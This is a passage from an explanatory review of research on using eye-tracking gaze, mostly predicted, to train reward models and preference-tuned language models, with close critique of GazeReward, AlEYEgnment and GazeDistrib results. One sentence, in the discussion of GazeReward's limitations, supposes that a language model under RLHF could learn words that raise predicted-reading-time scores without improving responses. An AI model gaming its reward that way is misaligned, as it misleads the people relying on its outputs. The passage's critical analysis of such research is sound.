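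The most interesting result in the table is that generated scanpaths helped the classifier as much as recorded gaze did. The seven readers were labelling the sentiment of each snippet while the eye tracker recorded them, so their gaze could have reflected their judgement. The generator had learned only from people reading newspaper sentences, so the readers' opinion of the snippet was apparently not what helped the classifier. For the last row, Khurana and colleagues let the training signal from each task adjust the generator too. This gave the best results on all six tasks, although there is less reason to think that a generator adjusted this way imitates people.

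*Longer Fixations, More Computation* (2023) studies networks that spend more computation on words with longer fixations. Human fixation data had limited effect in these networks, but "model fixations", which came from the network itself, gave promising results.

Deng and colleagues built a different kind of generator, Eyettention (2023), which predicted only which word the eye lands on next. *Eyettention II* also predicts where within the word the eye lands and how long it stays. Scanpaths are difficult to model because they involve both the order of the words in the sentence and the order in which the eye visits them. The network processes both sequences and connects them through an attention mechanism, which weighs the words by their relevance to the next fixation. It predicts one fixation at a time from the text and all the fixations so far. Deng and colleagues cite five studies in which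 simulated gaze improved language models, so Khurana and colleagues' gains are not an isolated finding. Those gains are small enough, however, that they could easily depend on the classifier.

### How accurate prediction is in 2026

Clark and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models can estimate reading times when prompted. They asked for a time in milliseconds for each word of a sentence and compared the answers with average gaze durations from OneStop, the corpus of *Guardian* articles. The estimates explained 27% of the variance between words, and 35% when the prompt included three worked examples. After fine-tuning on 303 sentences, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, explained 57%, more than a regression on word length, frequency and surprisal.

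The method was unreliable, though. Fine-tuning made the Gemma and Qwen models worse, and in one case the fine-tuned model explained only 8% of the variance. The Llama model sometimes wrote code instead of reading times. On recordings in which people pressed a key to see each word, the best fine-tuned model explained 21% of the variance.

Cekini and colleagues built RoBERTa-RT, which predicts the average total reading time of each word. They trained it on 78,881 words from OneStop, GECO and MECO, a corpus of short encyclopedic texts. About 72% of the words come from the Agatha Christie novel in GECO. They also trained three larger or newer language models, and four conventional predictors that used 15 features such as word length, frequency, surprisal and the properties of neighbouring words. RoBERTa-base, the smallest version, did best. Li and Rudzicz had also found it slightly better than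 RoBERTa-large, so a bigger network does not seem to help with this little data.

RoBERTa-RT's error was 15.0 milliseconds per word on held-out OneStop articles and 16.1 on Provo, which was not in its training data. The average reading times were 193 and 200 milliseconds per word, so the error is about 8%. But these are errors in the mean for a whole text, where overestimates for some words cancel underestimates for others. This mean also varies little between texts. Among the news articles that Cekini and colleagues later analysed, the standard deviation of the predicted mean was 15 milliseconds, about as large as the error.

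RoBERTa-RT is also not much more accurate than simpler methods. On Provo, a random forest using the 15 features had an error of 16.5 milliseconds, less than half a millisecond worse than RoBERTa-RT. The gap was wider on OneStop, where the random forest's error was 19.0 milliseconds and RoBERTa-RT's was 15.0, perhaps because RoBERTa-RT had learned something particular to *Guardian* articles or to the people who read them. As in the 2021 contest, simple properties of words seem to account for most of what is predictable in reading times.

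Cekini and colleagues used RoBERTa-RT to compare human and machine writing. They had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, rewrite news articles while keeping the facts, which gave them 496 pairs of original and rewritten articles. No one recorded eye movements for these texts, so all the reading times below are predictions.

| Average per article | Human original | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
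| Predicted time per word (ms) | 229.9 | 233.4 |
| Predicted total time (s) | 117.1 | 115.6 |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |

RoBERTa-RT predicted slightly longer reading times per word for the rewrites, but less time overall because they were shorter. The rewrites used longer, rarer and more varied words, though each word was more predictable from the ones before it. The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is statistically significant, since random errors largely cancel over 496 pairs. A systematic error would not cancel, and one is possible because RoBERTa-RT had trained only on text written by people. Word length could also explain nearly all of the difference. In the OneStop recordings, each extra letter added about 13 milliseconds to the total reading time of a fixated word, so the rewrites' 0.3 extra letters per word would add roughly 4 milliseconds.

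In this example, a reward for shorter reading times would score the rewrites higher if it used total time, but the originals higher if it used time per word.

### From edited prose to chat responses

These predictors were trained on a novel, newspaper articles, encyclopedia text and film reviews. Unlike those texts, chat responses often contain bullet points, headings or code, and they follow a question that the reader has just asked. They can also be much longer than the training material. The test sentences in the 2021 contest had about 18 tokens each, whereas Lopez-Cardona and colleagues gave the predictor a whole prompt and response, cut into overlapping stretches of 512 tokens. Training data made up mostly of single sentences includes few examples of people going back several sentences to check a claim. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list the small and unsuitable training data as a limitation.

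Participants in these studies also mostly read to understand, often before answering comprehension questions, while an annotator reads to decide which of two responses is better. Purpose can strongly affect how people read. For example, OneStop participants who saw the questions first read faster.

New texts of a familiar kind seem to be the smaller problem. RoBERTa-RT's predictions were less accurate on Provo by only about one millisecond per word. ScanTextGAN fell short of the human benchmark by 0.08 on newspaper sentences and 0.09 on Wikipedia paragraphs. Its largest shortfall, 0.11, was on snippets whose readers were labelling sentiment, but these also included tweets, so the task may not be the cause. Sentiment labelling is the closest any of these tests comes to people judging what they read, and none of the tests involved a choice between two responses.

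Averaging over readers removes individual differences. Suppose half the readers of the earlier advice on rice know the name "Bacillus cereus" and spend 250 milliseconds on it, while the other half don't know it and spend 750. A predictor trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average, 500 milliseconds, which matches neither group.

Predicting an average reader's gaze may be enough for some uses. A reward model also gives one score for everybody, and Deng and colleagues argue that gaze used as an extra input doesn't have to come from a particular person. But an average cannot show which annotators hesitated. One version of *Eyettention II* learns individuals' reading habits if their recordings are in the training data. A chatbot using it would first need to record each user's eye movements.

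## The first preference-training experiments with gaze, 2024

Two research groups used gaze in preference training in 2024. Both used predicted gaze, so they needed no eye tracker and no readers. One group used the predictions to build the preference pairs. The other kept the annotators' choices as labels and gave the predictions to a reward model as input alongside the text.

### Gaze as a way to build preference pairs

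Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues proposed using eye-tracking data as implicit feedback for DPO in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, presented at a workshop in July 2024. Their task was controlled sentiment generation, in which a language model learns to write text with a given sentiment, typically a positive film review. Rafailov and colleagues had used the same task to test DPO. Since DPO needs pairs of texts, Kiegeland and colleagues used gaze to help rank texts, so that the higher-ranked of two could serve as the chosen response.

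*Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, a review by Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), reports that the gaze came from Eyettention, the 2023 scanpath generator. That version predicts no durations, so the signal contained the order of fixations but no reading times. The review groups the experiment with methods that reorder the text, giving a network the words in the order the eye visits them, repeating words for return visits and leaving out skipped ones. The invented reader in the first section, for example, would turn "The short answer omits the date" into "short answer omits answer omits date". Researchers had already used such sequences to classify sentiment.

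Kiegeland and colleagues concluded that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal for tuning language models, and they called for tests on other tasks. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025), two of whose authors had worked on the experiment, later described its results as promising. Both statements are appropriately modest. The gaze data came from a scanpath generator, not from people reading the film reviews, so the experiment could show that predicted gaze is usable in DPO, but not that people's gaze reveals which text they prefer.

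Sentiment is also unusually easy to rank, because a few words usually give it away. Chat responses are harder to rank, since one can be friendly but wrong, or correct but useless to the person who asked. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) studied the same sentiment-ranking task with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used recordings from 12 people who had read about 400 film-review sentences and tried to infer the sentiment of each. A model based on Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, then had to pick the more positive of two sentences. The text alone was enough for it to be right 79.3% of the time. Adding the EEG recordings raised this to 82.9%, while adding random noise instead lowered it to 75.4%.

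Lopez-Cardona and colleagues criticise the experiment by Kiegeland and colleagues for being specific to one task and dataset, and for ranking criteria that make poor use of gaze. The first criticism is clearly right. The second has some merit, because a ranking reduces a scanpath to a single decision and discards information about which words drew attention.

### How GazeReward combines gaze with text

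In October 2024, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues published GazeReward, a reward model that takes gaze measures for every token as input. They presented it as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025.

GazeReward starts with one of the two word-level predictors from the previous section. The predictor receives the same prompt and response as the reward model, without the special tokens that mark chat turns, and outputs one to five gaze measures per token. Its weights are frozen while the reward model trains, so the gaze values for a response stay the same throughout. The tuned version of Khurana and colleagues' scanpath generator, by contrast, could drift away from human reading as it was trained on the task.

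A language model cannot use these values directly because it takes its input as embeddings, which in Llama 3 8B are lists of 4,096 numbers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues therefore added a small network, the projector, which turns the measures for one token into 128 numbers and then into a gaze embedding of 4,096. During training, it drops some values at random to keep the network from memorising the data. The projector has 0.53 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language model, and they trained it along with the reward model.

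Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two ways of combining the gaze embeddings g with the text embeddings h:

GazeConcat: [start marker, g₁, …, g_w, end marker, h₁, …, h_n]

GazeAdd: [h₁ + g₁, h₂ + g₂, …, h_n + g_n]

GazeConcat places the whole gaze sequence in front of the text and adds two marker tokens, whose embeddings the model learns in training. If the prompt and response come to 300 tokens under both the gaze predictor's tokenizer and the language model's, the input has 602 positions. The text embeddings are unchanged, but no label links each gaze embedding to its word, so the language model has to learn the correspondence, even though its tokenizer often splits words differently from the predictor's.

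GazeAdd keeps the input at 300 positions and adds each token's text and gaze embeddings number by number. If the text embedding begins 0.20, −0.10, 0.40 and the gaze embedding begins 0.05, 0.30, −0.10, the language model receives a vector that begins 0.25, 0.20, 0.30. This explicitly matches each gaze embedding to its token, but the language model no longer receives the word in the form it was trained on.

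Addition also requires exactly one gaze embedding for each text token, so the software must transfer the values from the predictor's tokens to the language model's. It works out which tokens make up each word in both systems, then matches the words. With Huang and Hollenstein's predictor, this step inflates the reading times of long words. With Li and Rudzicz's predictor, the software assigns a word's whole value to its first language-model token and zero to the rest. Chat-format tokens also receive zero.

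Lopez-Cardona and colleagues illustrate this with the word "astrophotography", which Llama 3 divides into four tokens. The matching step adds a fifth, the line break before the word. Li and Rudzicz's predictor gives the word a total reading time of 24.53. The line break receives all of this time because it comes first, and the four pieces of the word receive zero. GazeAdd therefore assigns the reading time of at least some words at the start of a line to the line break before them. The method may still work, because the language model can look back at the line break when it processes the word, but the gaze values are less faithful than the description of the method suggests.

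Lopez-Cardona and colleagues fed the combined embeddings into the ordinary reward model from the first section and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. The text-only baseline starts from the same language model and trains on the same pairs, without the gaze embeddings.

### Data, feature sets and training

The preference pairs came from two public datasets. In OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked chat messages in 35 languages. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept only the English part, because both gaze predictors had been trained only on English, and paired the two most distinct responses to each prompt. This gave 6,567 pairs for training, 1,160 for validation and 416 for testing.

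In HelpSteer2, several annotators rated each response from one to five on helpfulness and four other qualities. The response with the higher helpfulness score in each pair was treated as the chosen one, giving 5,938 training, 1,049 validation and 364 test pairs. Paired responses can therefore differ only slightly in helpfulness. The OASST1 pairs should be easier, since Lopez-Cardona and colleagues selected them for being distinct.

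They compared three sets of gaze measures:

- One measure: total reading time from Huang and Hollenstein's predictor.
- Two measures: total reading time and first fixation duration from Li and Rudzicz's predictor.
- Five measures: all five word-level measures from Li and Rudzicz's predictor.

The reward models started from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, or Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on human feedback. Mistral 7B has results only for GazeConcat, because the software functions needed to match its tokens did not yet exist. Each Llama model has results for both ways of combining gaze and text, so the three feature sets give 15 comparisons with a text-only baseline on each dataset.

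Lopez-Cardona and colleagues avoided the expense of training the full models by using QLoRA, which stores the language model's weights in compressed 4-bit form, leaves them fixed, and trains small matrices added to them. They also trained the input embeddings and the layer that outputs the score. Each run went through the training pairs twice in batches of eight, or about 1,600 updates on OASST1 and 1,500 on HelpSteer2. They kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation pairs.

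The researchers tuned the training settings for both the baseline and GazeConcat, then reused those settings for GazeAdd. Tuning the baseline made the comparison fairer, because a gain over an untuned baseline would have been weak evidence that gaze data helped.

### Results in percentage points

The two tables give the accuracy of each text-only baseline and the percentage-point gains from adding gaze, with the relative gain from the paper in brackets. All figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

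| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only accuracy | 65.9% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| GazeConcat, one measure | +3.1 (4.7%) | +3.8 (5.9%) | +1.3 (2.1%) |
| GazeConcat, two measures | +4.1 (6.3%) | +5.7 (8.8%) | +4.7 (7.1%) |
| GazeConcat, five measures | +4.3 (6.6%) | +6.0 (9.2%) | +3.9 (5.9%) |
| GazeAdd, one measure | +3.0 (4.6%) | +3.4 (5.3%) | – |
| GazeAdd, two measures | +3.1 (4.7%) | +2.8 (4.4%) | – |
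| GazeAdd, five measures | +4.3 (6.6%) | +4.0 (6.1%) | – |

| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only accuracy | 54.7% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| GazeConcat, one measure | +6.4 (11.8%) | +5.8 (10.8%) | +3.5 (6.5%) |
| GazeConcat, two measures | +5.9 (10.9%) | +4.6 (8.6%) | +1.9 (3.4%) |
| GazeConcat, five measures | +3.8 (7.0%) | +7.0 (13.2%) | +4.6 (8.5%) |
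| GazeAdd, one measure | +7.6 (13.9%) | +9.1 (17.0%) | – |
| GazeAdd, two measures | +5.6 (10.2%) | +6.0 (11.3%) | – |
| GazeAdd, five measures | +4.9 (9.0%) | +5.3 (10.0%) | – |

Gaze improved accuracy in all 30 comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points on OASST1 and 5.5 points on HelpSteer2. The highest accuracies were 71.5% and 62.4% respectively, both with Llama 3 8B.

The "accuracy gains of over 10%" that the paper's introduction lists among its contributions are relative. The largest gain on these two datasets, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is 9.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as 17.0% because 9.1 is 17% of 53.3. The same gain in points looks larger in relative terms when the baseline is lower. Relative figures are especially poorly suited to preference accuracy, where random guessing already scores 50%.

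No way of using gaze was consistently best. With the two Llama models, GazeConcat did at least as well as GazeAdd for every feature set on OASST1, but GazeAdd did better in four of six cases on HelpSteer2. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write that the single measure from Huang and Hollenstein's predictor was best in most cases, but in their tables it comes first in only three of the ten combinations of dataset, language model and method, all on HelpSteer2. They also write that the three additional measures from Li and Rudzicz's predictor helped in only one case, and that the five-measure set sometimes did worse than the baseline. But in the tables, five measures did better than two in six of ten cases and never did worse than the baseline. These experiments therefore give little support to the claim that first fixation duration and total reading time contribute most to the gains.

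### How much 416 test pairs can show

On OASST1, each test pair accounts for 0.24 percentage points. The gain from 65.5% to 71.5% is therefore a difference of 25 pairs, and the average gain is a difference of 16. With so few pairs, a different selection of test questions could have noticeably changed the results.

The standard error measures this uncertainty. For an accuracy p on n pairs, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

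The text-only version of Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 65.9% on 416 pairs. The standard error is √(0.659 × 0.341 / 416) = 0.023, or 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from 61% to 70.5%. On HelpSteer2, with 364 pairs and accuracies closer to 50%, the standard error is 2.6 points.

The paper's own margins are mostly much smaller. For the text-only Mistral model on OASST1, the margin is 0.1 points, which describes how much accuracy varied between training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same 416 pairs. If those pairs happen to favor the models with gaze, they do so under every seed, so the margin can be tiny even when the choice of test pairs adds a lot of uncertainty.

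Comparing the two intervals would be too strict, however, because both models answer the same questions. If a pair is easy, both get it right, and it has no influence on the difference between them. Only pairs on which the models disagree matter. Write b for the number of pairs that only the model with gaze gets right, and c for the number that only the baseline gets right. A standard test, McNemar's, uses

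z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and values above about 2 would be unusual if gaze made no difference. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report accuracies, which determine b − c, but not how often the models disagree, which determines b + c. The table works out z for two plausible rates of disagreement.

| Gain | Net pairs gained | z if models disagree on 20% of pairs | z if models disagree on 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
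| OASST1, average gain (3.8 points) | 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| OASST1, largest gain (6.0 points) | 25 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| HelpSteer2, average gain (5.5 points) | 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| HelpSteer2, largest gain (9.1 points) | 33 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

An average gain on OASST1 falls short of the usual threshold either way, while the largest gain on HelpSteer2 easily passes it. These values are for one model with gaze and one baseline, and averaging over three seeds would make them somewhat more favourable.

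The largest gains are also likely to be partly luck, because each is the best of six noisy results for the same language model on the same test pairs. Averaged over all six versions, Llama 3 8B gained 4.3 points on OASST1 and 6.3 points on HelpSteer2. These averages are better estimates of what someone would gain by adding gaze without knowing in advance which version would do best.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mark 15 of the 30 gains as statistically significant, based on the three seeds. The 6.0-point gain on OASST1 is not one of them. Its baseline, which doesn't use gaze, varied in accuracy by 2.1 points between seeds, much more than the other baselines did, so part of the gain may come from a baseline run that scored unusually low by chance.

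The version with gaze was more accurate in all 30 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be, because up to six comparisons share each baseline and all the comparisons on a dataset share its test pairs. Still, the gains appear on two separate test sets and with three language models, so the version with gaze probably is more accurate under these training conditions. The size of the gain is much less certain, and so is the role of gaze, since the only comparison is with a model that receives no extra input.

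On HelpSteer2, the text-only baselines had accuracies of 53.3% to 54.7%, within two standard errors of chance, so these test results cannot establish that any one of them learned to recognise the more helpful response. Part of the reason may be that many pairs differ only slightly in helpfulness. But the models with gaze reached 62.4% on the same pairs, so the baselines missed something they could have learned. Adding gaze may help much less when a model has already learned the task.

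### RewardBench and baselines below chance

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also used RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, to test models trained on OASST1. It consists of 2,985 prompts from chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The prompts differ from the training data, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model generalizes. The last column of the table shows the accuracy each baseline would have if the response with the lower score counted as the better one.

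| Language model | Text-only accuracy | Best accuracy with gaze | Gain in points | Gain given in the paper | Text-only accuracy with scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.4% | 11.5 | 24.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 58.5% | 7.6 | 14.8% | 49.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 60.5% | 19.3 | 46.9% | 58.8% |

These are by far the largest gains in the paper and the hardest to interpret, because two of the three baselines are below 50%. With 2,985 pairs, the standard error is only about 0.9 points, so sampling error cannot explain this. Mistral's text-only model is almost ten standard errors below chance, so it must have learned something that made it rank the rejected responses higher.

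One possible explanation is that the model learned a shortcut on OASST1 that fails on RewardBench. For example, if the volunteers tended to choose longer responses, a reward model that learned to score length would do fairly well on other OASST1 pairs but worse than chance on a benchmark where the longer response is more often the wrong one. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

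Reversing Mistral's scores would have raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 58.8% without any gaze data, only 1.7 points below the best version with gaze. Reversal is not a serious alternative, since it would reduce the same model's accuracy on OASST1 from 66.3% to 33.7%. But the 46.9% improvement is weak evidence that gaze helps, because a model can gain almost 18 points on this benchmark by reversing its preferences, without getting any better at telling the two responses apart.

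The result for Llama 3 8B is easier to interpret because its baseline is close to chance. Its gains ranged from 1.6 to 7.6 points depending on the version. GazeConcat beat GazeAdd by 1.3 to 6.0 points with all three feature sets on both Llama models. But the RewardBench results have no margins for different seeds, and a baseline that varied by 2.1 points on the OASST1 test might vary on RewardBench too.

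Even the best model with gaze scores the wrong response higher in about two out of five cases. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues present the benchmark as a side result, meant to show what gaze adds when the language model stays the same. They did not intend to compare their models with larger reward models that had more training.

### Small models and missing steps

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the baselines' low RewardBench scores to small models, all under 9 billion parameters, and small training sets. This would explain accuracies near 50%, the level expected from guessing, but the Mistral baseline scored much lower. Small datasets may still have contributed by giving the models too few examples to learn that a shortcut doesn't always work.

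Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' broader defence is that each comparison uses the same language model with and without gaze, so its weaknesses affect both sides. They apply the same reasoning to contamination. Meta and Mistral disclosed little about their training data, and the language models may have seen some of the preference data before, but any benefit would also apply to the baseline. This is a good argument that the gain exists, but it doesn't help predict the gain for a better reward model, which might extract most of the useful information from the text without predicted reading times. They list larger models, larger datasets and training without QLoRA as next steps, but note that these would be expensive.

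A second limitation is that they did not train a language model with GazeReward. Preference accuracy is only an intermediate goal, and they acknowledge that someone still has to check whether higher accuracy leads to better responses. They suggest using the reward model in RLHF or in rejection sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model selects the best.

A reward model with 71.5% accuracy would select the better response in about six more of every 100 OASST1 test pairs than one with 65.5%. This estimate probably doesn't apply to pairs written by a single language model, because those responses tend to be alike, while the test pairs contain the most distinct responses available, often by different volunteers. RLHF is an even harder test, because the language model could learn to use words whose predicted reading times raise the score without improving the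 response.

The third limitation is that the experiments recorded no one's eye movements. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used predicted gaze measures, which they call "(artificial) implicit feedback", so they could not test whether readers look differently at responses they prefer. They recommend recording people's eye movements as they read text written by language models, which would make that test possible and provide more suitable training data for the predictors.

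## Gaze in the training loss, the token rewards and text generation, 2025 to 2026

GazeReward feeds predicted gaze to the reward model as an input. Later researchers tried using gaze to weight the DPO loss, to divide a reward among tokens, and to help choose the next word as a model writes. Two of these projects used people's recorded eye movements, which neither 2024 experiment had done.

### Gaze as a weight in the DPO loss

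A preference pair records which response an annotator preferred, but not how strongly. Developers can ask annotators for grades or margins, but these cost extra. In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar and colleagues hoped to get a graded signal from reading. They chose grammaticality judgments, where the psychology is fairly clear. Readers slow down and look back when they meet an error. Earlier studies had found that severe errors disrupt reading immediately, while milder oddities have weaker and later effects.

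The recordings came from CoLAGaze, a dataset that the same three researchers published in 2025. It contains 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, as in the invented pair "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". Each of 42 participants read only one version of each pair. Bondar and colleagues kept the data from the 38 participants whose recordings were well calibrated, which left 5,814 readings, or about 19 per version.

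They turned each reading into a list of sentence-level measures, such as the share of eye movements that were regressions. To choose the measures, they started with a large set and dropped them one at a time, looking for the set that best predicted whether a sentence was grammatical. Write g⁺ for the measures from someone who read the grammatical version and g⁻ for those from someone who read the other. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the language model's representations of the two sentences, which are averages of its last-layer numbers over all tokens. The loss for a pair is

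loss = DPO loss + α · cos(h⁺, h⁻) · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The last factor is the distance between the two gaze vectors. Bondar and colleagues tried values of 0.05 and 0.10 for the small constant α.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.9. A pair with a gaze distance of 2 adds 0.18 to the loss, while a pair with a distance of 0.5 adds 0.045. Training can reduce either amount by making the representations of the two sentences less alike, and the push to do so is four times as strong for the first pair. The gaze distance only sets the strength of this push. The formula never compares the model's representations with gaze-based ones, although Bondar and colleagues describe the term as measuring the difference between them. Swapping g⁺ and g⁻ leaves the distance unchanged, so the model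 can learn which sentence is grammatical only from the labels.

Bondar and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and tested it on other sentences from CoLA, the collection that supplied the 153 pairs. The model classified one sentence at a time, without gaze data. The table gives accuracy and the Matthews correlation, which accounts for unequal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A correlation of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect classification. Test sentences are labelled "similar" if they resemble the training data in vocabulary and construction, and "different" if they don't. Results for all trained models are averaged over three seeds.

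| Training | Accuracy, similar | Accuracy, different | Correlation, similar | Correlation, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6% | 72.9% | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| Plain DPO | 72.6% | 67.2% | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO + cosine, no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| DPO + all gaze measures | 80.2% | 79.3% | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| DPO + counts only | 79.5% | 78.8% | 0.499 | 0.496 |
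| DPO + all measures, averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| DPO + counts only, averaged over readers | 76.2% | 73.1% | 0.472 | 0.436 |

With all gaze measures added, the model scored 7.6 points higher than with plain DPO on similar sentences and 12.1 points higher on different ones. This comparison overstates the benefit of gaze, because plain DPO made the model worse than it was before training. Bondar and colleagues suspect that plain DPO overfitted the model to the small dataset. The gains over the original model were about 3.5 and 6.5 points.

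Their most useful control keeps the cosine but leaves out the gaze distance. They describe this as setting the distance to zero, which would remove the whole term and leave plain DPO, so presumably they set it to one. This version gained 3.6 and 6.5 points over plain DPO, about half of the full improvement, without any gaze data. Gaze contributes more to the improvement in Matthews correlation on similar sentences, where the cosine alone accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

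I'm not convinced that the rest comes from what gaze reveals about the sentences. Nobody read both versions of a pair, so Bondar and colleagues drew 20 random pairings of readers for each pair of sentences. A large distance can therefore mean only that one reader looks back more than the other. Suppose two people read the grammatical version with 2 and 8 regressions, and two others read the ungrammatical version with 3 and 9. The averages are 5 and 6, so the sentences differ by 1. But the four possible pairings of readers give distances of 1, 7, 5 and 1, which average 3.5. Most of that distance comes from differences between readers, yet it makes the cosine term 3.5 times as strong as a distance of 1 would.

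Averaging over readers removes this noise, so it should help if the model benefits from information about the sentences, but in the experiments it lowered accuracy. Averaging can only shrink the distances, and adding measures to the vector can only increase them. The version with the largest distances, which used all measures from individual readers, performed best, while the version with the smallest, which used averaged counts, did no better than the cosine alone. Larger distances push the model harder to separate the sentences, which could explain much of the pattern. Averaging also left fewer distinct training examples, which may have contributed.

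A better control would shuffle the gaze distances among sentence pairs, which keeps the distances' size and spread but breaks their link to the sentences. Bondar and colleagues report no such test. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) includes a similar test for models that answer questions about images. Shuffling people's fixations across examples reduced the match between the model and human gaze to almost nothing, but accuracy barely changed (55.8% compared with 55.9%). Accuracy evidently did not depend on having the right gaze for each image. The same could be true of *AlEYEgnment*, although the tasks are very different.

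Bondar and colleagues also trained Eyettention, the 2023 scanpath generator, on CoLAGaze and used it to predict gaze for 30 more sentence pairs. The predicted scanpaths supplied counts but no durations. Compared with averaged counts from recordings alone, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on similar sentences and rose by 0.4 on different ones, both within the variation between seeds. The test was small and used the least effective gaze measures, so it is weak evidence about predicted gaze in general.

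### Dividing one reward among many tokens

RLHF normally rewards only the last token of a response and leaves the value model to estimate what the earlier ones contributed. In the notation of *RED* (2024), token t of a response with T tokens receives the reward

r_t = 0 for t < T, and r_T = R

where R is the score of the whole response, before the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, proposed dividing the score according to predicted total reading time. With tᵢ for the predicted time on token i, their method, GazeDistrib, gives that token

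rᵢ = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

The fractions add up to 1, so the whole response still receives R. Galliamov and colleagues reason that people look longer at the words that matter most to their judgement. Their gaze predictor gave nouns and verbs the highest values, around 0.23 and 0.27 on average, while prepositions and articles got about 0.04. Each word's value is the sum over its tokens, which favours long words.

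The table uses an invented response, "Rice keeps for a day", that scores 2, and treats each word as one token. It compares the standard reward, an equal division, and GazeDistrib using the average values for each part of speech. The last two columns use the same values multiplied by 10 and by 100.

| Token | All at the end | Equal | Gaze | Gaze × 10 | Gaze × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
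| keeps | 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.93 |
| for | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| a | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| day | 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The exponential makes the result very sensitive to the unit of time. On the scale of the listed averages, the reward is divided almost equally. With values a hundred times as large, one word gets 96% of it. Galliamov and colleagues do not specify which scale their formula uses, and gaze predictors exist on both scales. One of the predictors behind GazeReward can give a long word a value above 20. GazeDistrib may therefore have divided the reward almost equally, or it may have rewarded only a few tokens per response.

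Every token also receives a reward with the same sign as R, the reward model's score for the response, so the method doesn't have to assume that long reading times are good or bad. If the score is negative, the words with the longest reading times receive most of the penalty. But a response can contain both a correct explanation and a false claim, and if people would read both slowly, GazeDistrib rewards or penalizes them together.

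Dividing the reward among tokens in this way cannot change which response is best. Training aims to maximise the total reward, which is R however the method divides it, as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention. The language model may still learn faster or more steadily, or reach a better policy, since training rarely finds the best one. But the gaze data add nothing to the reward model's estimate of what people prefer.

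### Convergence speed and final quality

Galliamov and colleagues compared GazeDistrib with ordinary PPO, which gives the whole reward at the end of the response. They also trained a language model with a gaze-informed reward model, GazeRM, a step Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had left for later. GazeRM is the Mistral version of GazeReward with the gaze embeddings placed in front of the text, and it still gives its whole score at the end of the response.

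They tested two combinations of model and data. One was a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama, with prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The other was Mistral 7B with English prompts from OASST2, the successor to OASST1. Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so they evaluated every policy with a separate reward model not used in training. Its preference accuracy on HH-RLHF was 69%. The quality score in the table is the improvement over the starting model, averaged over three seeds.

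| Model and method | Steps to convergence | Final quality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, ordinary PPO | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |
| OpenLLaMA, GazeRM | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 |
| OpenLLaMA, GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral, ordinary PPO | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Mistral, GazeRM | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| Mistral, GazeDistrib | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Training converged about 1.5 to 1.9 times faster with gaze. Final quality was slightly higher with OpenLLaMA and slightly lower with Mistral, but the differences are small compared with the margins. Galliamov and colleagues describe performance in the published abstract as maintained or slightly improved, but it improved only with OpenLLaMA.

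The speed figures need some caution because the July 2025 preprint gives no rule for when a run has converged. Four of the six step counts also cannot be averages of three whole numbers (an average of 41.4, for example, would need a total of 124.2), so the researchers must have interpolated between steps or averaged in some other way. With one of the two starting models, rewards during training did not differ noticeably between methods, and the speed-up appeared only in the separate model's scores.

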